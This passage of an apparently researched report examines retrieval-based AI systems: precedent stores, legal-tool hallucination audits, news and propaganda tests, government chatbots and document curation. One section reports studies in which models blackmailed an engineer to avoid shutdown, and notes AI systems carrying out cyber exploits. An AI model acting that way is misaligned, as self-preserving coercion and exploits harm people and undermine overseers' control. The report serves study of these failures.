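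One request came from an Airbnb guest who wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers amenities that don't work but not minor inconveniences. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six attempts. The researchers then added three near-copies of the request that clearly deserved denial, such as one in which the guests had left the tap running. DeepSeek approved the refund in none of six attempts when these cases were recorded as denials, and in all six when they were recorded as approvals.

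The facts worked in the opposite direction. With no rulings shown, DeepSeek approved all six times next to the weak cases. Next to three strong ones, such as a stay with no running water, it approved none and called the guest's problem a minor inconvenience. The table shows how much each change raised or lowered the approval rate across all 65 requests, in percentage points:

| Model | Rulings changed from "deny" to "approve" | Weak cases replaced by strong ones, no rulings shown |
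|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (not significant) | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (not significant) | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (not significant) | −19.0 |

Some models' judgements changed with the facts of the cases but not with the rulings. Yao and colleagues offer two explanations, but their results can't distinguish between them. A model may use a strong case to identify what the current request lacks, or strong cases may simply raise its standard for approval.

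When a keyword search chose the cases from a store of 780, reversing every ruling in the store also moved DeepSeek's decisions 25 points toward the wrong rulings, or 16 points when the store held no near-copies of the request. In the experiment with three fixed cases, warning DeepSeek that past decisions might contain errors and that it should decide by the written criteria reduced the effect of the rulings from 39 points to 22.

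### Measuring consistency

The simplest measure of consistency is whether identical cases get identical verdicts. If a model approves a share a of its attempts at the same request, two people who make that request get the same decision with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

Without past cases, DeepSeek approved the hot-water refund half the time, so two guests would have a 50% chance of equal treatment. With three past cases that had the same ruling, it gave the same verdict all six times. Whether it always approved or always denied depended on those rulings, which the researchers could reverse at will, so stored precedents can make a system's judgements consistent without making them right.

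To check whether the verdicts were right, three people who didn't know the intended answers judged 40 of the requests using only the written policy, and settled their differences by discussion. DeepSeek's agreement with this panel rose by about 21 points when the recorded rulings matched the panel's answer and fell by about 19 when they contradicted it.

The strongest models agreed with the panel more often when they were given no past cases. Without them, GPT-6.1 Sol agreed in 95% of its decisions. When the search supplied cases with correct rulings, agreement fell by 15 points for Sol and 20 for Opus. Opus agreed with the panel 12 points more often when those rulings were reversed than when they were correct.

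This seems to conflict with Chen and Zhang's results, but their tests relied on the judgement of particular communities, which a model may not know. Yao and colleagues gave the models explicit criteria, so the past cases could add less, and the near-copies may have led the models to make misleading comparisons. For most of the 40 requests, the policy doesn't directly give the answer, so the panel's verdict is itself a judgement on a close case.

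Verdicts should also stay the same when someone rewords a case. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested this without retrieval. Small edits to a dilemma had little effect, but telling it from another point of view, or asking for the verdict before the explanation, systematically changed whom the models blamed. Borderline cases were the least stable. In the closest test of a system with a store, Meta disguised prompts with typos, extra spaces and similar changes. On prompts similar to its training data, *Class-RAG* averaged 0.938, compared with 0.908 for the same base model trained without a library. None of these studies tested whether stored rules keep a moral verdict stable when the point of view changes, so there is little direct evidence on the consistency that operators want most.

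### Norms in the store and norms in the model

The alternative is to train norms into the model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

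A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice, did equally well despite being quite different from the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader safety assessment than the ones trained on near-copies of the test. Another experiment reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% by training on stories of well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

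Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had misbehaved in notable ways, including cyber exploits against real people and systems. Lindsey also wrote that Anthropic increasingly needs to study its models' inner workings to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. The two accounts, both from Anthropic, are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near-copies of a test can fix the test result without fixing the wider problem. Their better methods worked on a limited set of scenarios, mostly with small and mid-sized models, and these results don't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

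Stored norms are much faster to change than norms learned in training. The health service could add a rule in an afternoon, while a new training run would take days or weeks and might alter other behaviour. The service can also keep a separate store for each region or forum. But the hate-speech experiment shows that a one-word edit can change decisions about people the edit doesn't mention, so retesting takes up some of the time saved.

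Anyone can read a stored rule, whereas a trained norm is spread across the model's parameters and is hard to infer from the training examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. Even with stored rules, the reason a model gives may not be the real one. When the reversed rulings led DeepSeek to approve the hot-water refund, it cited the policy's rule on amenities and not the past cases. *Class-RAG* provides even less explanation. The researchers trained it to cite examples, but in use it outputs only a verdict to save time. A reviewer can see which four examples it retrieved but not which of them affected the verdict.

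Training has the advantage when no stored rule fits. A retriever returns the nearest cases even if they have little to do with the question, and the I2P++ result suggests that such cases can be worse than none. Willats and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't classify correctly where the policy has a gap. Han and colleagues say that their two-part format may not capture conflicts between rules, such as a teenager's right to confidentiality and a doctor's duty to prevent serious harm. Where the rules have a gap or conflict, the model has only its trained judgement, and the advice experiment shows that this judgement can extend to situations the training examples didn't cover.

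An operator could also send a case to a person whenever the nearest precedent is too distant, and then store the person's ruling. None of these experiments tested what distance should trigger this. The ruling would need a second check before being stored, because a model like DeepSeek might repeat a mistake in every similar case.

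## Audits and incidents in deployed systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers usually chose the documents and could see which passages the model received. People who test a commercial product from outside see only the answer and perhaps a list of citations. They test what customers use, but they often have to guess whether the document store, the retriever or the model caused an error.

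### An audit of legal research tools

Two companies, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, dominate legal research in the United States, and both sell tools that answer lawyers' questions from the companies' own collections. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) audited three of these tools in *Hallucination-Free?*. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research retrieve from large bodies of court decisions, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, retrieves only from practical articles by the company's lawyers.

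The audit used 202 questions:

- 80 on general legal research, some of them from bar exam practice papers
- 70 on law that varies by place or has changed
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote a court's opinion
- 22 with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels.

The researchers registered the questions publicly before running the audit in spring 2024, so they couldn't choose questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. They marked the answers by hand. Another marker checked 48 of them and agreed with the original verdict 85% of the time.

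An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that didn't support its claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no citation for its main points. LexisNexis used "hallucination" more narrowly when it advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, meaning only that every link leads to a real document. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it cited a real case that another judge had decided.

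The audit also required a cited source to be valid law for the question. It therefore counted an answer that faithfully repeats an overruled decision as a hallucination, even though such an answer is grounded in the usual sense. By the same standard, an answer from the old fasting leaflet would be a hallucination.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
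|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17–18% | 45–47% |

GPT-4 without documents hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. But when the two Thomson Reuters tools gave complete answers, those answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. GPT-4 is also an imperfect no-retrieval baseline, because the researchers told it not to hedge and couldn't be sure which models the products used.

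### Tracing the legal errors

The tools list the documents they retrieve, but not the exact passages that the model receives. Magesh and colleagues compared these documents with the answers to estimate what contributed to each hallucination. The percentages can add up to more than 100 because a hallucination can have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
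|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source didn't apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model agreed with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

In some cases, it is clear whether the retriever or the model failed. The retriever failed when Lexis+ AI, asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated idea with a similar name. The model failed when Westlaw's tool stated that a court had recognised players' rights to what they created in the game Second Life, because the cited passage only reported what the defendant, the game's maker, had announced.

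Most of Ask Practical Law AI's incomplete answers result from its document store, whose articles don't cover the general body of law. The cause of its error about abortion is less clear. Its answer applied the "undue burden" test, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022, although all three articles it cited discussed that reversal. The system seems to have retrieved the right articles, which suggests that the model made the error, but the passages the model received from them may not have mentioned the reversal.

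A legal publisher can't simply delete overruled decisions, as the health service can with old leaflets, because lawyers sometimes need to read them. The system therefore has to recognise that these decisions no longer apply. Westlaw marks them with a red flag, but its AI tool seemed to suppress citations to flagged cases while still repeating their content. As a result, some of the claims most likely to be false had no citation for a lawyer to check.

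### The vendors' replies

Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, so the first version of the audit covered only one of the company's tools, Ask Practical Law AI. A spokesperson objected in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* that this tool was not meant for researching statutes and cases, and that the Westlaw tool was the right one for that. The company then granted access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two tools.

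Thomson Reuters' head of Westlaw products replied in a statement that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy, and that the audit included kinds of questions that customers rarely or never ask. LexisNexis told Lerner, a reporter for Law360 Pulse, that its internal research also showed a lower error rate than the audit did. It still promoted the audit's comparison with its rival, in *Stanford study finds Lexis+ AI provides accurate responses*.

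The audit's findings and Thomson Reuters's could both be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool errs on 40% of hard questions and 5% of easy ones. An audit in which 80% of the questions are hard will find errors in 33% of answers. If only 10% of customers' questions are hard, the company will find errors in 8.5%.

However, the audit's results by type of question don't fit this explanation well. The tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise, which lawyers probably seldom ask, and hallucinations were also common on general legal research. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes a legal blog's complaint that the vendors disputed the method and cited unpublished internal data.

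The marketing has since become more careful. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) found that LexisNexis had changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" in the title of a blog post about its citations. A lawyer who had quoted the original promise in court was fined $3,500. The article also calls the audit's figures outdated, because legal tools have improved greatly since 2024.

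### Newer legal evidence

The study closest to a retest, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), covers different products. Law firms contributed 200 research questions with model answers, and lawyers and librarians marked the responses without knowing who or what had written them. Three specialist legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy when they gave an answer, and ChatGPT, which searched the open web, scored 80%. On an overall score that also covered sources and presentation, the four products got 74% to 78%, and lawyers working without AI got 69%.

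The specialist tools scored six points higher on average for the quality of their sources. In this test, a dedicated legal collection made answers easier to verify but no more accurate. ChatGPT had better sources only for questions that required the latest information. When a question involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, three of the four products lost accuracy or other marks, and scores were about 14 points lower on average across everyone tested, including the lawyers.

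These scores probably overstate how well the market as a whole performs. Vendors had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took the test and then kept its results private, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. The questions also specified which jurisdiction's law to search, so the products did not have to work that out, a step that had caused errors in the earlier audit.

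A court-appointed lawyer used CoCounsel, a newer Thomson Reuters tool, to draft a brief in *United States v. Farris* (2026), decided by the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. The judges grew suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". According to passages of the ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), they then found three problematic citations, including a supposed quotation from the commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines. The authorities the lawyer cited were real, but the briefs contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* records that the court appointed a new lawyer and restarted the briefing, and that the original lawyer lost his fee.

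False quotations attributed to real authorities suggest that the search worked and the model invented the wording. The cause isn't certain, though, because nobody has published the passages that CoCounsel retrieved, and the lawyer had left the checking to his staff.

### News answers

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test AI assistants' answers to news questions. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They assessed 2,709 answers from the free versions, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*.

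The journalists found that 45% of answers had a "significant issue", meaning one that could materially mislead a reader. The EBU reports that 31% had serious problems with sources, such as missing or wrong attributions, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. The 45% includes answers that were true but credited the wrong outlet, so it is not a rate of false answers.

The overall rate of significant issues depends heavily on Gemini, which had them in 76% of its answers. If each assistant gave about a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The EBU and BBC report that sources were Gemini's main weakness, with serious problems in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for every other assistant. All four can draw on much the same public web, so the difference probably lies in how each product searches and attaches citations rather than in the available documents.

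On questions about BBC news, the share of the assistants' answers with significant issues had fallen from 51% in an earlier BBC test to 37%, according to ASIS International. Public broadcasters have a stake in the result, because assistants compete with them for readers and can damage their reputation by misquoting them.

For most individual errors, outsiders can't tell which part of the system failed. Particle News' *Global study finds AI assistants misstate news in nearly half of responses* reports that one answer named Francis as the current pope months after his death. The assistant may have retrieved an old article, or it may have relied on what the model learned in training before he died.

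### How propaganda gets in through the open web

A system that searches the web relies on documents that nobody curates and anyone can add to. Suppose someone invents a story about a politician, and a network of websites publishes many versions of it. Reliable outlets haven't covered the story, because it is new or too obscure to be worth denying. When a user asks about it, the pages that best match the question are the ones that repeat the story, so the retriever gives the model several sources that agree and none that dispute it. Schuster and colleagues showed that repetition alone can make models accept claims from a weak source.

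TechBriefly's *AI chatbots spread falsehoods in 33% of answers* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims and rates news sites, calls gaps in reliable coverage "data voids". The Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin sites based in Moscow, is one group that exploits them. The Decoder describes a test in which six of ten chatbots repeated the network's invented claim about the speaker of Moldova's parliament. The retriever worked as designed, since the false pages were highly relevant. The answers were wrong because the document store was contaminated and the models did not check the claim.

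Blocking known sites helps only for a while. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda sites in March 2025, but then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. A whitelist would exclude both, but it would also leave more questions unanswered, as happened in the experiments with vetted sources. Machine-written pages make the problem worse because they make claims easier to repeat. At least one pro-Kremlin site has increased its output with generative AI, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

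Contamination can also enter through training. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English, apparently because the state controls Chinese-language media. A seven-language audit by Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) in *AI Misinformation Monitor* found that chatbots failed more than half the time in Russian and Chinese, counting both false claims and non-answers as failures. The audit doesn't distinguish failures caused by bad search results from those caused by bad training data.

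### NewsGuard's figures before and after web search

NewsGuard regularly tests chatbots on ten false claims from the news. It asks about each claim neutrally, then with a question that assumes it is true, then with a prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025, by which time chatbots had widely adopted web search:

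| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Remaining answers | 51% | 65% |

The title is accurate, but the share of answers that avoided the falsehood also rose, because the chatbots stopped declining to answer. Under the scoring used earlier for the cancer chatbots, where c is the penalty for a false answer, these chatbots scored 51 − 18c in 2024 and 65 − 35c in 2025. They improved only if c is below 14/17, or about 0.82, so they got worse by the standards of anyone who thinks spreading a falsehood is at least as bad as a sound answer is good.

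Web search may be only part of the cause. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers had also updated the chatbots to answer more prompts, and each round uses new claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026.

An experiment that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July 2026 had more favourable results. They asked six popular chatbots, all with web access, two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true, such as one asking why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The test left out the prompts designed to defeat safeguards, so the improvement on NewsGuard's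 earlier figures may partly reflect easier questions.

The same experiment also tested ordinary search engines, which most audits leave out. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood without challenge. A chatbot failed completely only if its answer never questioned the story and reached the wrong conclusion. By these lenient standards, chatbots failed less often than search results, while the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's mostly failed to.

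Some answers fell between success and failure. Meta AI wrongly attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, and said only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that impersonated the magazine. The false attribution may have come from a retrieved page or from the model's failure to detect the impersonation.

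Anthropic's Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed than in answers that succeeded. This suggests that bad retrieval contributed to the failures, but a lack of reliable coverage could also explain the pattern, since it would make Claude more likely to cite such sources and make a story harder to debunk.

Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, no longer produces summaries for the failed queries that NPR sent to the company. A retest with those queries would therefore show an improvement even if Bing handled new false stories no better than before.

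### GOV.UK Chat

Government chatbots should be an easier case, because the operator also publishes the documents. Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) built GOV.UK Chat to answer questions on topics such as tax, benefits and visas, using guidance from the government's website.

*The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), by the Government Digital Service (GDS), describes how GDS tested GOV.UK Chat in small trials in 2023 and then invited 1,000 people to a private pilot. Nearly 70% of users of the early version found it useful. But GPSJ, a public-sector magazine, quotes GDS as admitting that some answers were less accurate than the site requires and that there were a few hallucinations. More than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions in the two public pilots that followed, according to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

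GDS's accuracy figure rose from 76% to 90%. *UK's AI chatbot proves smarter but hits a fundamental tech wall* (2026) attributes the gain to more powerful models and better data science. If that is right, many of the early errors came from the model or the retrieval rather than from mistakes on the government's pages. The changes also made the chatbot slower, and it now takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer.

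GDS also made the chatbot ask follow-up questions when a request was unclear. The chatbot now answers 88% of in-scope questions, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. If 90% of those answers are accurate, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer.

Some of the rest may be more misleading than they look. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* discusses a reported answer that didn't mention a threshold in the rules or ask for the information needed to apply it. The official guidance was sound, so the document store doesn't seem to be at fault. Either the retriever missed the passage on the threshold, or the model left it out. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists groundedness as one of its six evaluation criteria, but that measure doesn't penalise omissions.

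GOV.UK Chat launched quietly in the government's app on 26 March 2026, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) announced it publicly in May, according to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026). Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that the app had 563,000 registered users at that point, and that they can choose whether to use the chatbot. GDS planned to extend the chatbot to the website later in 2026.

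### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City released its chatbot in autumn 2023 so that business owners could check the city's rules. In 2024, the newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY found that it gave advice that would lead businesses to break the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that the chatbot told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage and told shops they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

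The cash law was about three years old when the chatbot launched, so there had been time to include it. The page about it may have been missing from the document store, the retriever may have failed to return it, or the model may not have used it. The reporting doesn't show which of these happened, and each would need a different fix.

The city left the chatbot running after the first reports. A city commissioner had earlier mentioned an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds led to a lawsuit, and said, "That can't happen to government," according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024). Officials added warnings that users shouldn't treat answers as legal advice, corrected some answers, and apparently limited the questions the chatbot would answer. A new mayor called it "functionally unusable", and the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026. The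 chatbot's foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000 to build.

MyCity and GOV.UK Chat had very different outcomes, but their error rates can't be compared. Journalists looked for serious errors in MyCity and published the ones they found, without counting correct answers, while GDS published an average for GOV.UK Chat. GDS also tested with growing groups of users before launch, while New York made most of its known corrections after launch. The earlier testing may have helped GOV.UK Chat, but GDS also had two more years of progress in language models. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found the wider MyCity project poorly managed, but this finding concerns contracts and oversight, not the cause of wrong answers.

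### Why these rates differ from laboratory results

In the mouth cancer experiment, models with access to the guideline hallucinated in 4% of answers, compared with 17% to 33% for the legal tools. But the mouth cancer questions came from the guideline itself, while the legal auditors deliberately asked about overruled cases and conflicts between courts. NewsGuard asks only about claims it knows to be false, so its rates don't apply to news questions in general.

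The document stores also differ. A single guideline rarely contradicts itself, but a law library contains decisions that later courts rejected, and the web contains pages written to deceive.

Longer answers are also more likely to be counted as wrong when a single error fails the whole answer. If each claim has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with four claims has an 11% chance of containing an error, and one with twelve claims has a 31% chance. In the legal audit, Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, which may explain part of the gap between their error rates.

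Most audits also have no version of the product without retrieval to compare it with, so they can't show how many mistakes retrieval prevents or causes. They can still show that a tool makes mistakes, which was enough to refute the claim that legal tools had eliminated hallucinations. Audit results go out of date quickly because companies change their products without notice. Magesh and colleagues saw the answers from Lexis+ AI change during their study.

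Incidents show that a kind of error can happen and what harm it does, but not how often it happens. According to Vals AI, more than 370 cases of court filings with invented citations or faulty legal analysis from AI had been reported worldwide by October 2025. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers had prepared with AI, how many errors went unnoticed, or how many of the tools used retrieval. The count could rise because the tools got worse, because more people used them, or because judges watched more closely for errors.

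Operators can see the real mix of questions and inspect the retrieved passages, so they are best placed to find out which part of the system failed. They also choose the test, define accuracy and decide what to publish. GDS reports that all 508 attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat into harmful answers failed. If those attempts were a random sample of future attacks, the true success rate would very probably be below 0.6%, but real attackers will look for methods the testers didn't try.

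In a reply published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a British government minister describes the evaluation of GOV.UK Chat as independent. The minister also names Anthropic, which supplies the chatbot's model, and the government's own AI Security Institute as partners in building and testing the chatbot's safeguards. Outside reviewers could establish more if they drew a random sample of real questions from the operator's logs and saw the passages retrieved for each.

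## How a context store is maintained

Many of the wrong answers in experiments and audits occurred because documents were outdated, contradictory or missing. Preventing such errors takes curation, the continuing work of choosing, checking, dating, correcting and removing documents in the context store.

Three official bodies give advice that applies to this work. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency, lists voluntary actions for organizations that use generative AI. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint advice from security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It deals mostly with training data, but also with data that a running system uses. Only DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), from the conference of Germany's data protection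 authorities, is specifically about RAG. All this advice rests mainly on professional judgement. Experiments support some of the steps:

| Step | Main support |
|---|---|
| Admission rule and named owner | Professional judgement |
| Checks of origin and accuracy | Official guidance; experiments show the harm of false documents but not which checks catch them |
| Labels for version and date | Experiments |
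| Splitting by meaning | Mostly professional judgement |
| Removal of duplicates | Experiments on repeated claims |
| Settlement of contradictions | Experiments on detection, professional judgement on who decides |
| Removal of superseded documents | Experiments on outdated passages |
| Retraction checks | Small tests of research tools |
| Gap filling | Theory and professional judgement |
| Access rights and tampering controls | Law and official guidance |

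### One revised guideline

Suppose the health service took its old fasting rule from a guideline on cholesterol testing. The 2021 edition required every patient to fast for twelve hours. The 2024 edition requires fasting only for patients with a history of high triglycerides. A patient leaflet, the standard appointment letter and the receptionists' handbook all quote the old rule.

An administrator replaces the guideline and changes nothing else. When a patient asks, "Can I have breakfast before my cholesterol test?", the retriever might return these passages:

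| Rank | Passage from | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patient leaflet | Fast for twelve hours |
| 2 | Appointment letter | No breakfast on the day |
| 3 | New guideline | Patients may eat, with one exception |
| 4 | Receptionists' handbook | Tell callers to fast |
| 5 | Leaflet on cholesterol-lowering drugs | None |

The ranking is invented but plausible, because the leaflet and the letter use patients' everyday words while the guideline uses clinicians' terms. Three passages support the old rule and one supports the new. Models make more mistakes when given an outdated passage alongside the current one, and they favour claims that appear more than once, so the chatbot may well tell the patient to skip breakfast. That answer would be fully grounded and could cite three of the health service's own documents. If the system passed on only the top two passages, the model would not receive the new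 rule at all.

The old guideline may also still be in the index. The retriever searches the index, not the original files, so replacing a file has no effect until software deletes the old passages from the index and adds the new ones.

Similarity scores can't separate an old rule from its replacement. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". A question about the policy matches both versions almost equally well. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) describes a 2020 construction contract that requires Grade 25 concrete, with amendments in 2022 and 2024 that make Grade 40 the correct answer. An ordinary search returns all three clauses without showing which is in force. The paper claims that this practically guarantees a false or conflicting answer. That claim is too strong, because the models in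 Ouyang and colleagues' tests often answered correctly when given both versions.

### Admission rules and owners

An admission rule sets out in writing what may enter the store and who decides. In *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup*, Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues (2025) describe one for a planned assistant that would help people on shift at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, deal with detector faults. Only sources the experiment already uses officially, such as approved procedures and selected log entries, may enter the store. Experts then give each document a type, subject tags and a period of validity. The paper is a proposal, so it has no results on how well the rule works.

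The health service's rule might admit only documents that a named clinician has approved, and exclude drafts, slides and emails. In *Companies can build RAG in days*, an account of business systems, Sayyad (2026) argues that teams need to know who owns a piece of information, where it came from and when someone last updated it. If the appointment letter has no owner, nobody has the job of noticing that it is wrong.

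Owners also need to know which documents depend on theirs. If each document's record lists the sources it quotes, software can use those lists to find every document that quotes a given source. When the guideline changes, its owner then gets the names of the leaflet, the letter and the handbook, and of the people responsible for them. Assigning ownership to a post, such as the head of the blood-test clinic, is sensible because it then passes to a successor when someone leaves.

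### Checks of origin and accuracy

NSA and its partners recommend using authoritative sources where possible and recording the path data takes into the system. They also recommend a hash check, in which software computes a short code from a file and compares it with the code the publisher provides. Any change to the file changes the code, so a match confirms that the health service has the guideline as published. The check would not catch a mistake in the published edition.

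The DSK advises against using documents from unknown or untrustworthy sources. An operator that adds outside sources must check that they are suitable and accurate and that using them is lawful. In the DSK's view, systems that add a web search usually don't meet these requirements. The experience with the Pravda network supports this strict position.

The same network shows why one of NSA's suggestions works poorly for a context store. For data gathered from the web, such as pictures and captions for training, the agencies suggest trusting content that appears on many different sites, since an attacker would have to alter all of them. But a group that runs many sites can publish a false news story on every one, so counting sites would make the story look more trustworthy. Counting independent publishers would be safer, although establishing who is independent takes more work.

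NIST tells organizations to verify that RAG data is "grounded". In most RAG research the term describes answers, but NIST applies it to the documents. An operator could read the instruction as requiring someone to trace each claim in a document to a reliable source.

The person who checks accuracy should read the text as the software extracted it. Vach and colleagues found that a table that is correct in a PDF can become a jumble of numbers in the index. Sayyad describes product limits stored in a spreadsheet that the software never read properly.

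### Labels for date, version and place

Labels let software separate documents that similarity scores can't. The two editions of the guideline might have these:

| Label | Old edition | New edition |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Regional cholesterol group | Regional cholesterol group |
| In force | March 2021 to May 2024 | From June 2024 |
| Status | Replaced | Current |
| Applies in | This region | This region |
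| Next review | None | June 2027 |
| Quoted by | Leaflet, letter, handbook | Nothing yet |

The best evidence for such labels comes from *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025), which used 869 questions about 882 versions of software documents. One question was about a setting that PyTorch, a programming library, gained in version 2.1. When the question was about version 2.0, an ordinary search ranked the page for 2.0 last of seven, because the pages for later versions all discuss the setting.

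With ordinary retrieval, models answered between 34% and 58% of the questions correctly, depending on the model. They were much more accurate with a simple filter that identified which document and version a question was about, then searched only passages with those labels. For GPT-5.4 mini, the filter raised accuracy from 40.5% to 85.5%.

The full system reached 94.4% with the same model. When it builds the index, it also compares each version with the next and stores a description of what changed. This helps with questions such as "When did patients stop having to fast?" The old guideline requires fasting and the new one doesn't, but the date of the change might not appear in either. On amended British laws, the full system raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 24.5% to 74.8%.

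These gains are probably larger than an ordinary operator would see, because Stuhlmann and colleagues mostly chose questions whose answers depend on the document version. Patients will hardly ever name an edition, so for them the filter can exclude every passage that isn't in force today. This is safer than showing models the dates and relying on them to use the newest passage, because outdated passages never reach the model.

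But a filter that relies on status labels can miss outdated content. The health service's leaflet is probably labeled "current" because it is the latest edition, even though it quotes a rule that has lapsed. Filtering would remove the old guideline but leave all three documents that quote it, which is why the label listing those documents matters.

Dates can also be misleading. Stuhlmann and colleagues point out that versions 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 of the Python programming language came out on the same day. If the health service reprinted its old leaflet in 2025, the reprint would be newer than the 2024 guideline but still wrong. The label should therefore give the date when someone last confirmed the content.

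Software can do much of the labelling. Stuhlmann and colleagues took version labels from file names and headings in one test and used a language model to extract them in another. Accuracy differed by at most three percentage points.

When rules vary between regions, a document's region matters as much as its date, since a neighbouring health service may still require fasting. Kim and Singh, in *How Ring scales global customer support with Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases*, describe a support chatbot for Ring, Amazon's home security company, that filters content by label for ten international regions. Their article is an operator's account on a vendor's blog, not a controlled test.

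Labels also help users. Mermer and colleagues plan to show each retrieved passage's version and date next to the answer, so that an operator on shift can spot an old procedure.

### Splitting rules from their exceptions

A well-labelled guideline can still mislead if the software separates the rule that patients may eat from its exception for people with a history of high triglycerides.

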